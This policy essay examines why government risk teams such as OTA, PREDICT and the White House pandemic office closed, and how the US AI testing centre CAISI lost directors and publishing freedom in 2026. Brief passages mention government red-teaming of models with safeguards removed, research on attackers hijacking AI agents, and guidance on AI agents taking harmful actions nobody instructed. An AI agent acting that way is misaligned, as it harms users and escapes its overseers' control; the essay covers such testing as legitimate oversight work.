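The same newspaper published a reply three days later from Tim Morrison, who had led the office that took over the work. Morrison (2020) wrote in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* that the administration had merged three overlapping directorates, which covered arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefence. The NSC staff had quadrupled to nearly 400 people since the Clinton years, and officials of both parties thought it was too big. His combined team had drafted a national biodefence strategy in 2018 and coordinated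 the American response to Ebola in the Congo.

Both writers were defending their own records, but they disagreed about the facts less than their headlines suggest. The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office* pointed out that Cameron acknowledged biological experts remained in the White House. J. Stephen Morrison had noted in 2018 that Ziemer's team was still there. The administration merged the staff and abolished both the separate directorate and the only senior post devoted to the subject. How much that post mattered is still disputed.

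There is some evidence on each side. The merged office was still aware of the risk of pandemics. At a biodefence summit in April 2019, where Tim Morrison also spoke, the health secretary, Alex Azar, named pandemic flu as the danger that most kept him up at night, according to CNN (2020). But in November 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank that had published J. Stephen Morrison's criticism, called for the government to restore the directorate. Nobody knew about COVID-19 at that point, so the recommendation was not made in hindsight.

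Nobody can say how much difference the directorate would have made in early 2020. The American response had several other problems, including faulty test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and designing those kits would not have been a White House coordinator's job. A senior official might have noticed the testing failure sooner and forced agencies to work around it, but this is a guess. President Biden's administration restored the directorate after the pandemic began.

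### PREDICT and the end of a contract

PREDICT was a programme for finding new viruses in animals before they infected people. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started it in 2009 and spent about $200 million on it over two five-year funding cycles. A team at the University of California, Davis led the work with partners that included EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit research group. Most of the researchers were therefore outsiders working under contract, although a USAID official, Dennis Carroll, oversaw the programme.

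By January 2020, PREDICT had identified 1,100 unique viruses, helped 60 laboratories and trained 6,200 people in 30 countries, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2020). TribLive reports 1,200 viruses, including more than 160 new coronaviruses.

The second cycle ended on 30 September 2019, less than two months before the virus that causes COVID-19 probably began to spread. USAID gave the programme another six months to write up its results, but no more money. Fieldwork stopped, and the partner organisations laid off dozens of scientists and analysts.

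During the 2020 election campaign Kamala Harris said that Trump had cut PREDICT. A USAID spokeswoman replied that the agency had not cancelled it and its ten-year "life cycle" had ended, as International Business Times' *US Virus-Hunting Project Back On Track After Untimely Expiration In 2019* reports. The contract had indeed ended, but USAID had renewed the programme once before and could have had a successor ready when the money ran out. Carroll, who retired at around that time, said the programme had "essentially collapsed" by January 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). If so, its support inside the government had faded well before the contract expired.

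The evidence that closing PREDICT deprived the world of an early warning of COVID-19 is weak. PREDICT had collected viruses for ten years without identifying the one that caused the pandemic. Some virologists doubted the approach, arguing that most animal viruses never spread to people, that viruses change quickly, and that watching for unusual illnesses in humans would give better value. A few months after the fieldwork had stopped, a laboratory in Wuhan that had worked with PREDICT quickly identified the new virus.

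The more likely loss was the ability to help other countries at short notice. USAID seems to have agreed. From 1 April 2020 it paid for a six-month emergency extension so that PREDICT's scientists could help foreign laboratories detect the virus, according to UC Davis' *PREDICT Receives Extension for COVID-19 Pandemic Emergency Response*. The extension was worth $2.26 million, less than a quarter of what the programme spent in an average six months. By then some of the people who knew the network best had lost their jobs.

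In 2021 USAID launched another virus-hunting programme, the $125 million DEEP VZN, which met stronger opposition. USAID ended it early, in 2023, after critics warned that collecting unknown viruses could itself start an outbreak.

### The pandemic office that lost its staff

After COVID-19, Congress tried to ensure that the White House would always have a pandemic team. The PREVENT Pandemics Act became law on 29 December 2022 (Sekar, 2023, *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*). It created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President. Unlike the 2016 directorate, which had existed only because a president wanted it, the new office had a basis in the U.S. Code.

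The office opened in mid-2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general. Its staff held regular meetings of the departments that respond to outbreaks, wrote a response playbook, and coordinated work on bird flu and mpox. Estimates of its peak size range from 15 to more than 20 people, perhaps because some counts include staff on loan from other agencies.

Trump had said during the 2024 campaign that he would close the office. His administration inherited six of its staff in January 2025. By March only one was due to remain, and it was unclear whom that person reported to, according to a CNN report by Goodman. By the end of June the office was empty. The administration did not need Congress to repeal the law in order to empty the office, and had not asked it to.

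Accounts differ on who ran the pandemic office. In February 2025 several outlets reported that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, had become its director, and NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* repeated this in July 2026. One of the office's former leaders, writing for Think Global Health, says the appointment never happened. By this account, Parker ran the separate NSC directorate for biosecurity, which Biden had restored, and took on some of the pandemic office's work as its staff left. This version is probably right, since the former leader worked there. Parker resigned in July 2025, which left both teams without a head.

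For about a year the White House had no dedicated pandemic team. In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Congo, it brought in Sara Brenner from the health department to lead the pandemic office and Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, to work on outbreaks at the National Security Council. The office had no staff other than Brenner at that point. In November 2026 KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed her as director, while the post of coordinator for global health security was vacant.

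The White House says that three of its policy councils share responsibility for pandemic preparedness and work closely with the agencies. Its spokesman Kush Desai denied that the country had become less able to respond. The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* reports that he pointed to the government's aid, evacuations and travel restrictions in response to the Ebola outbreak. Former officials who spoke to NOTUS praised both appointees but said two people could not coordinate the whole government.

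The former officials' best evidence is the delay in new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. In 2025 Trump paused this research by executive order and told the White House science office to produce the rules within 90 to 180 days. More than a year later, the office had not released them. One former official blamed constant turnover among the White House staff who handle the subject. The rules were contentious and might have been late anyway, but under Biden the pandemic office had helped finish similar policies.

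### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce ended because it had largely done its job. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, pressed for a dedicated team, and ministers announced it in April 2020. It was part of the business department, but Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor who became its chair in May, reported directly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. She recruited people from the drug industry to work alongside civil servants and specialists from the Ministry of Defence. Ministers later modelled their first AI taskforce on it.

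Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so the taskforce backed several. Suppose each candidate had a 30 per cent chance of success and the chances were independent. A country that ordered seven vaccines instead of one would cut its chance of having none that worked from 70 per cent to 8 per cent. The real chances were linked, because vaccines built in the same way may fail for the same reason. The taskforce therefore spread its orders over four technologies. By the end of 2020 it had secured access to more than 350 million doses of seven vaccines.

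The taskforce also put money into factories and helped to set up a register through which hundreds of thousands of people volunteered for trials. On 8 December 2020 Britain became the first country to give people the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial. The medicines regulator and the National Health Service share the credit for that date, but Britain would have had few doses to give without an early order.

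Bingham left at the end of 2020, as she had planned. The taskforce kept buying booster doses until October 2022, when the government split the taskforce's work between two permanent bodies. The UK Health Security Agency took over the supply of COVID-19 vaccines, and the Office for Life Sciences took over efforts to attract vaccine companies to Britain.

Much of the useful work carried on. The supply contracts continued, and in December 2022 the government signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which agreed to build a vaccine factory in Oxfordshire. That gave Britain a way to make mRNA vaccines in a future pandemic.

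Other parts of the plan were cancelled or stalled, some before the taskforce closed. In 2021 the government cancelled its order with Valneva, which was making a more traditional type of vaccine in Scotland. In 2022 the American company Catalent bought an unfinished vaccine manufacturing centre that had received large amounts of public money, and later put the project on hold. Bingham has criticised the government for letting much of what the taskforce started lapse.

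Some of this was reasonable, since Britain already had more vaccine than it could use and a department cannot justify emergency spending forever. But the taskforce's main strength was a group of people who could judge an unproven vaccine and negotiate with the company making it. Most of the industry recruits had come for the crisis and had careers to return to, and their judgement was harder to transfer to a permanent agency than the contracts were.

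### Comparing the causes

| Team | Reason officials gave | Other likely causes | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Savings and duplication | New majority, resentment over missile defence | The law, and later a science team at GAO |
| NSC health directorate, 2018 | Streamlining | Change of party, new national security adviser | Most of the staff, in a merged office |
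| PREDICT, 2019 | End of a ten-year programme | Fading support inside government | Trained staff and laboratories abroad |
| White House pandemic office, 2025 | Other councils share the work | Change of party, anger over COVID-19 policy | The law, a playbook and, from July 2026, one official |
| Vaccine Taskforce, 2022 | End of the emergency | Spare doses, pressure on spending | Contracts and functions in two permanent bodies |

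Saving money was a serious motive only in the closure of OTA, and even there the sum was less than 1 per cent of the legislative budget. The White House pandemic office would have needed about $9 million a year at its largest, based on IFP's figure for the cost per post at CAISI. That is too little for budget savings to explain why the federal government emptied the office.

All four American closures came after control of the White House or Congress had passed to another party, but the timing makes the link more convincing in some cases than in others. The House subcommittee voted to abolish OTA five months after the new majority took office, and the pandemic office lost its last staff member just as quickly. The NSC directorate lasted sixteen months under Trump and closed only when a new adviser arrived. PREDICT lasted more than two and a half years under Trump and stopped on its scheduled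 date, so the change of party may have affected only whether anyone fought to renew it.

A team can also close without a change of party. Britain's Conservatives both created the Vaccine Taskforce and wound it up. Teams that governments build in a crisis, like this one, can skip the usual rules because of the emergency, but once it ends, somebody has to make a new case for keeping the skills they have gathered.

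Controversy over their work seems to have hurt teams more by weakening their political support than by directly causing their closure. Republicans had complained about OTA's missile defence study for a decade before they closed the office. The White House still contrasts its approach to pandemics with the lockdowns and vaccine mandates it associates with Biden. In both cases a team had become linked with one party's policies, which gave the other party little reason to protect it, however useful its routine work might have been.

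Creating a team by law does not guarantee it funding or staff. OTA still exists in law more than thirty years after its last report, but Congress stopped funding it. Congress also required the White House to have a pandemic office, but the president left it without staff for a year.

### What the closures cost

The clearest harm from closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the time it took to rebuild. Congress went seven years without any technology assessment of its own and 24 years without a team approaching OTA's size. At first it asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. Congress either found other sources of advice or did without.

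It is much harder to establish whether closing OTA led to worse laws. Representatives who wanted to revive OTA in 2025 credited one of its studies, on computers at the Social Security Administration, with saving more than $350 million, enough to pay for OTA for about 16 years. They also credited OTA with the end of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a costly attempt to make substitutes for oil. But oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, and Congress might well have closed the corporation without OTA's advice. Congress has also lost other expertise since 1995. The number of committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, so it would be difficult to blame any particular mistake on OTA's absence.

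The best evidence that losing the pandemic teams did harm is that governments later moved to restore them. USAID paid PREDICT's scientists to return to work six months after their funding had stopped. Biden restored the NSC directorate, and the Trump administration appointed a head for the pandemic office in the middle of an Ebola outbreak. Officials do not usually rebuild something they consider useless, though after a disaster they also have a strong reason to be seen to act. These decisions do not show how many lives the teams would have saved if their work had not been interrupted.

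### The closures nobody remembers

Famous closures are a poor sample, and they make closure look more foolish than it may be on average. People still write about the NSC directorate because a pandemic began less than two years after the 2018 reorganisation, and about OTA because former staff and physicists in Congress have campaigned for it ever since it closed. If COVID-19 had arrived in 2030, the reorganisation would probably get little attention. A team that closed because its work was bad, or because the danger it studied turned out to be small, would have few defenders, and nobody would write opinion articles about it.

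Studying only the teams that closed also makes it easy to misjudge causes. In an invented example, a government has 100 risk teams, and 60 of them go through a change of governing party. Twenty teams close, including 12 of those 60. Someone who studied only the closures would see that most followed a change of party and might call it the main cause. But 8 of the other 40 teams also closed. The closure rate was 20 per cent in both groups, so the change of party made no difference.

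A change of governing party is clearly dangerous for a team, but many teams survive one. The AI Security Institute kept its funding when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, although ministers later changed its name and narrowed its remit. NASA's asteroid programme has grown under presidents of both parties. GAO's science team survived 2025 even though a House subcommittee had voted to halve GAO's budget.

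Research on American agencies in general gives a better idea of how likely a team is to close. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 (85 per cent) still existed fifty years later. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Much of the difference is probably because Kaufman started with established organisations, whereas Lewis followed new ones from their creation. Most catastrophic-risk teams are young, so Lewis's figure is more relevant to them.

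Neither study looked separately at teams that work on rare dangers. A researcher could fill this gap by listing every such team that a few governments had in, say, 2000 and finding out what became of each. The list would have to come from old staff directories and budget documents, because a search of the news would find mainly the teams whose closure somebody later regretted.

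## How can a team keep its independence and outlast the government that created it?

CAISI, the American AI testing centre, survived the change of president that left the White House pandemic office without staff. But by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had apparently stopped publishing its test results. A team can outlast the government that created it and still lose much of its independence, so keeping it open may do little to protect its findings.

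### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under an executive order rather than an act of Congress. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the time that censorship and regulations had long hidden "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

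The mandate changed too. NIST (2026) listed the centre's aims in slides from March. The first was to spread AI through the American economy, and the second was to encourage other countries to adopt American AI. The rest concerned competition with China and the security of American systems. In 2023, Britain had instead left the promotion of AI to policy officials and given its institute only testing and research.

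The centre kept testing models even though many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. It also led a taskforce through which the National Security Agency (NSA), the energy department and others shared their expertise on dangerous capabilities.

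Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The director of NIST has also run the centre since then.

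### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that defends critical infrastructure to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models. The three would also decide which models were powerful enough to fall under the order, and the head of the NSA would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI already tested models for cyber capabilities, so the order gave other agencies control over part of CAISI's field.

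A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker. But a pause on all reports also holds back results that would be of little use to an attacker. The British institute published its success rates for Claude Mythos within six days of the model's announcement.

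Senator Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Budd, 2026). He argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's new role but wanted the two bodies to work together. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", wording that would still let officials withhold a great deal.

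The letter had no obvious effect. In July, Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI could benefit from more resources, but the reports did not resume. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre was no longer publishing its research.

The centre still publishes advice, so that description is slightly too broad. On 16 October it and two other agencies issued guidance on what to do when an AI agent takes significant harmful actions that nobody instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft. Such documents help companies test their own models, but the public does not learn from them which models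 did badly.

### The position in December 2026

On 29 September Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and by mid-October CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* lists its other leaders as the heads of the competition regulator and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's technology chief. None of them runs the testing centre or NIST. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to set out the risks and the government's role, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

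Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

Both could turn out to be right. In the summer the government restricted Anthropic's most capable models, and Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days earlier. The test results apparently had little influence on the decision, which depended more on an argument among presidential advisers and business leaders. CAISI had some distance from the White House at that point, but this did not help it much because the decision-makers did not have to listen to it.

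### The bills that would write CAISI into law

Members of Congress have been trying to give the centre a legal basis since 2024. A House bill that year had the support of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). It passed in committee but never became law. A similar Senate bill also stopped after the committee stage, and senators from both parties introduced a new version in February 2026, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports.

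| Bill | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate, February 2026) | Put the centre into law and widen federal powers to hire AI experts | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act (House, June 2026) | Authorise $100 million a year, move the centre out of NIST and let it license outside auditors | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House, June 2026) | Put the centre into law inside NIST, with $20 million a year | Approved 29–0 in committee |
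| American AI Security Act (House, November 2026) | Require companies to submit powerful models to the NSA before release | Sent to committees |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has come closest to passing. Its 16 June draft would give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These powers could have made CAISI harder to ignore when the government restricted Anthropic's models. The draft would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules, on salaries up to the vice president's.

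The bill would protect publication less. The director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the draft sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. A director who published against the White House's wishes could therefore lose the job as quickly as Burns did.

The centre would also need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had supplied. It is unclear whether this covers test results from a model the developer has lent, but the developer could argue that it does. The centre can download many Chinese models without asking anyone, so it could freely publish their faults while staying silent about similar faults in American ones. Its reports could then mislead readers even if every result in them was correct.

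Under the draft, the law would also expire five years after it took effect. The draft creates no board and gives the centre no power to regulate. The House Science Committee says its later version made "conforming and technical changes", and members added standards for AI agents. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit on expert hires and then withdrew the idea.

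There was no obvious sign of a vote by the full House by early December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new cross-party group on AI safety already has more than two dozen House members.

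A bill as mild as Obernolte's could well pass in the new Congress. A bill requiring the centre to publish its results would be harder to enact, because the president could veto it and the Democrats' majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

### What each protection costs

**A founding statute** prevents a president from abolishing a team by cancelling an order. It also lets a later government revive the team without a new law, as when the White House appointed a director to its empty pandemic office. But a statute cannot make anyone staff or fund a team. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, even though the office lost its funding and closed. The main drawbacks of seeking a statute are delay and compromise. Britain's institute, which was set up without one, was testing models within months. Supporters of an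 American statute have spent more than two years without getting one, and have had to offer an expiry date and a small budget.

**Multi-year funding** makes hiring easier and protects a team from one bad budget, but legislators lose a yearly chance to stop work that is going badly. It also doesn't prevent a government from moving the team or restricting its work. British ministers had already set aside several years of funding for the AI Security Institute when they moved it to another department, and longer-term funding for CAISI would not have prevented the order to stop publishing.

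**A bipartisan board** could have made Burns much harder to remove if dismissing a director had required votes from both parties. But it can also leave a team without supervision if one party refuses to appoint its members, as the House did with the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A board that had to approve every study would be too slow for AI, because a company may release a new model before the members next meet. A board that only appointed the director and settled disputes over publication would do less harm.

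**A right to publish** deals most directly with what happened in June. A law could, for example, require the centre to release a summary of each test within 60 days of a model's launch, unless a security official told the relevant committees in writing why releasing it would be dangerous. The official could still block a report, but Congress would know. But companies might share fewer models, and ministers might ask for fewer tests if they could not control the timing of bad news.

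**An established host agency** lends a small team credibility and keeps it running through a crisis. NIST, which hosts CAISI, had a director who could take over when Fall left. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth and whose secretary works for the president. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the energy, defence or state departments. The energy department has supercomputing links and national security experience, but a department used to secret work might publish even less.

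**Supporters in several parties** may want the same team for opposite reasons. Salvador and colleagues, writing for a think tank that supports Trump, want Congress to protect CAISI's mission from political turnover because they fear a future government would impose diversity policies on it. Many Democrats presumably worry more about what the current government might do. A team can keep both sides happy by avoiding subjects they disagree on, but some of those may be important. Broad support can also be weak. All 29 committee members who voted supported the CAISI bill, but their votes did not bring back the reports.

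Only two of the six, a right to publish and a board that controls the director's job, would have addressed the centre's main problems in 2026, and the bill that has made the most progress includes neither.

### Dependence on the companies being studied

A government can buy a car and crash-test it without asking the manufacturer, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased AI model, because only the developer has a copy. Developers cooperate with CAISI voluntarily. NIST (2026) says they frequently give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the model itself is capable of. According to NIST's slides, companies also waive the terms of service that would stop testers from trying to break a model's safeguards, and CAISI shares its results with them confidentially.

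The centre also relies on outside organisations for some of its tests. In October Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

In Britain the dependence is also financial. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the Alignment Project's supporters. For biosecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits, while the government is spending £165 million, according to Eastern Eye. At face value, the full credits would make up 55 per cent of the total.

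#### Why governments may have no choice

No government has its own frontier model to practise on, and a law requiring access could take years. Even with such a law, a foreign developer might choose not to sell its model in the country. Testers who refused companies' terms would have to wait until the public could use a model, when any danger would already be spreading.

Biologists who turned down credits might have to defend against AI-assisted attacks with worse tools than the attackers have. Outside money also lets a programme do more, and the Alignment Project would probably have funded far fewer projects without it.

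#### How it could weaken findings

Testers who need access to a company's next model have a reason to soften their criticism of its previous one. Even without being dishonest, they might choose slightly milder words, give the company another month to respond, or leave a sensitive subject until next year. The company also decides which version to share and when, so testers may never see what would have worried them most.

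A researcher whose grant comes partly from OpenAI may hesitate to propose a study that could show OpenAI's methods to be hopeless. Funders appoint outside advisers partly to prevent this, but advisers can have interests of their own. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which has given a grant to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but a funder can publish which advisers took no part in which decisions.

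The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators the companies choose. This is overstated, given the British institute's work, but the concern about companies choosing their own evaluators is reasonable.

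#### What the evidence suggests so far

There is little direct evidence that a company has changed a government team's findings. The British institute publicly reports major gaps in every leading model's safeguards, which a team controlled by a company probably wouldn't do. Pressure would be more likely to show in what the institute keeps private, such as which companies were slow to fix the gaps.

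In the United States, the order to stop publishing came from the government. Either before the order or soon after it, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, the Associated Press reports. Companies may support a testing team without welcoming scrutiny, since a tester that cannot block a release is little threat to them. They could also influence a team through the politicians who oversee it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

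Still, a team can reduce its dependence without giving up access. It can agree on the terms of publication before anyone knows the results, including a set period for the company to fix any faults. It can put donations into a common fund whose donors have no say over which projects get funded. It can also pay for some work on open models, which no company can withdraw once researchers have downloaded them.

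Compulsory access would end the testers' reliance on developers' goodwill. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, under which developers would have to give the NSA their model and details of its training and safety tests before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30 more, and the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Because the NSA is an intelligence agency, the public might learn less than it does from a voluntary system like Britain's.

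### Does a new name protect the work?

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI institutes in 2025, and both institutes kept much of their expertise. Britain's dropped its work on bias but continued to grow. At CAISI, the American institute, Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in July 2026. CAISI had also continued the research on how attackers hijack AI agents that it first described in January 2025, before the renaming. An institute that insisted on keeping its old name and priorities might have lost its experts along with its funding.

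The choice of subjects changed more in the United States. The government's AI plan of July 2025 asked NIST to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and CAISI did so. The plan also told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to AI risk. The government made a political choice by asking about propaganda in foreign models and not about misinformation in general, even if Chinese propaganda is a legitimate thing to measure and the scientists do their work well.

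Neither renaming shows that officials made testers change a result. Such interference would be hard to detect, especially now that the American results are private. Outside researchers could check for it by repeating some of the centre's published tests and seeing whether any errors tended to favour American companies.

About a year after CAISI took its new name, it lost its directors and its freedom to publish, so the name did not protect it for long. Britain's institute had powerful allies in government and several years of funding, which may explain its success better than the change from "safety" to "security". A new name seems to help a team survive a change of government, but its future after that depends on whether ministers still want to hear from it.

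### The case for letting governments redirect or close teams

Elected governments have good reasons to resist these protections. Unlike a minister, a scientist who spends ten years on the wrong danger cannot be voted out. Specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own field, and a team that nobody can close has less reason to admit that its subject has turned out to be minor. A new government also cannot move a protected team's money to a risk it considers more urgent.

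Protections also bind governments of every party. If the Biden administration had entrenched its AI Safety Institute, Trump's voters could fairly have complained that they had won an election and could not change a small research office. Democrats may feel the same in a few years about the Super Intelligence Force. An absolute right to publish is also risky, because a government may know something secret that makes publication dangerous, and the scientist may not know it.

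These arguments justify control over a team's subjects, budget and existence. They are much weaker grounds for hiding or altering its findings, because voters need those findings to judge whether the government chose well. A minister who thinks a team is wasting money can say so and close it. If the minister keeps the team but stops it from publishing, the public still pays for the research and cannot tell whether anyone has acted on it.

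A fairly modest compromise would therefore be to make a government disclose when it closes a team or withholds a report, without forbidding either. The law could require it to give the legislature a few months' notice before closing a team, publish its reasons, and keep the team's data where a successor could find them. It could also have to tell a committee whenever it withheld a report. These rules would have forced the White House to explain why its pandemic office was empty, and to defend the silence at CAISI in June instead of leaving Congress to learn about it from a newspaper. They would not have saved the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed openly after a debate.
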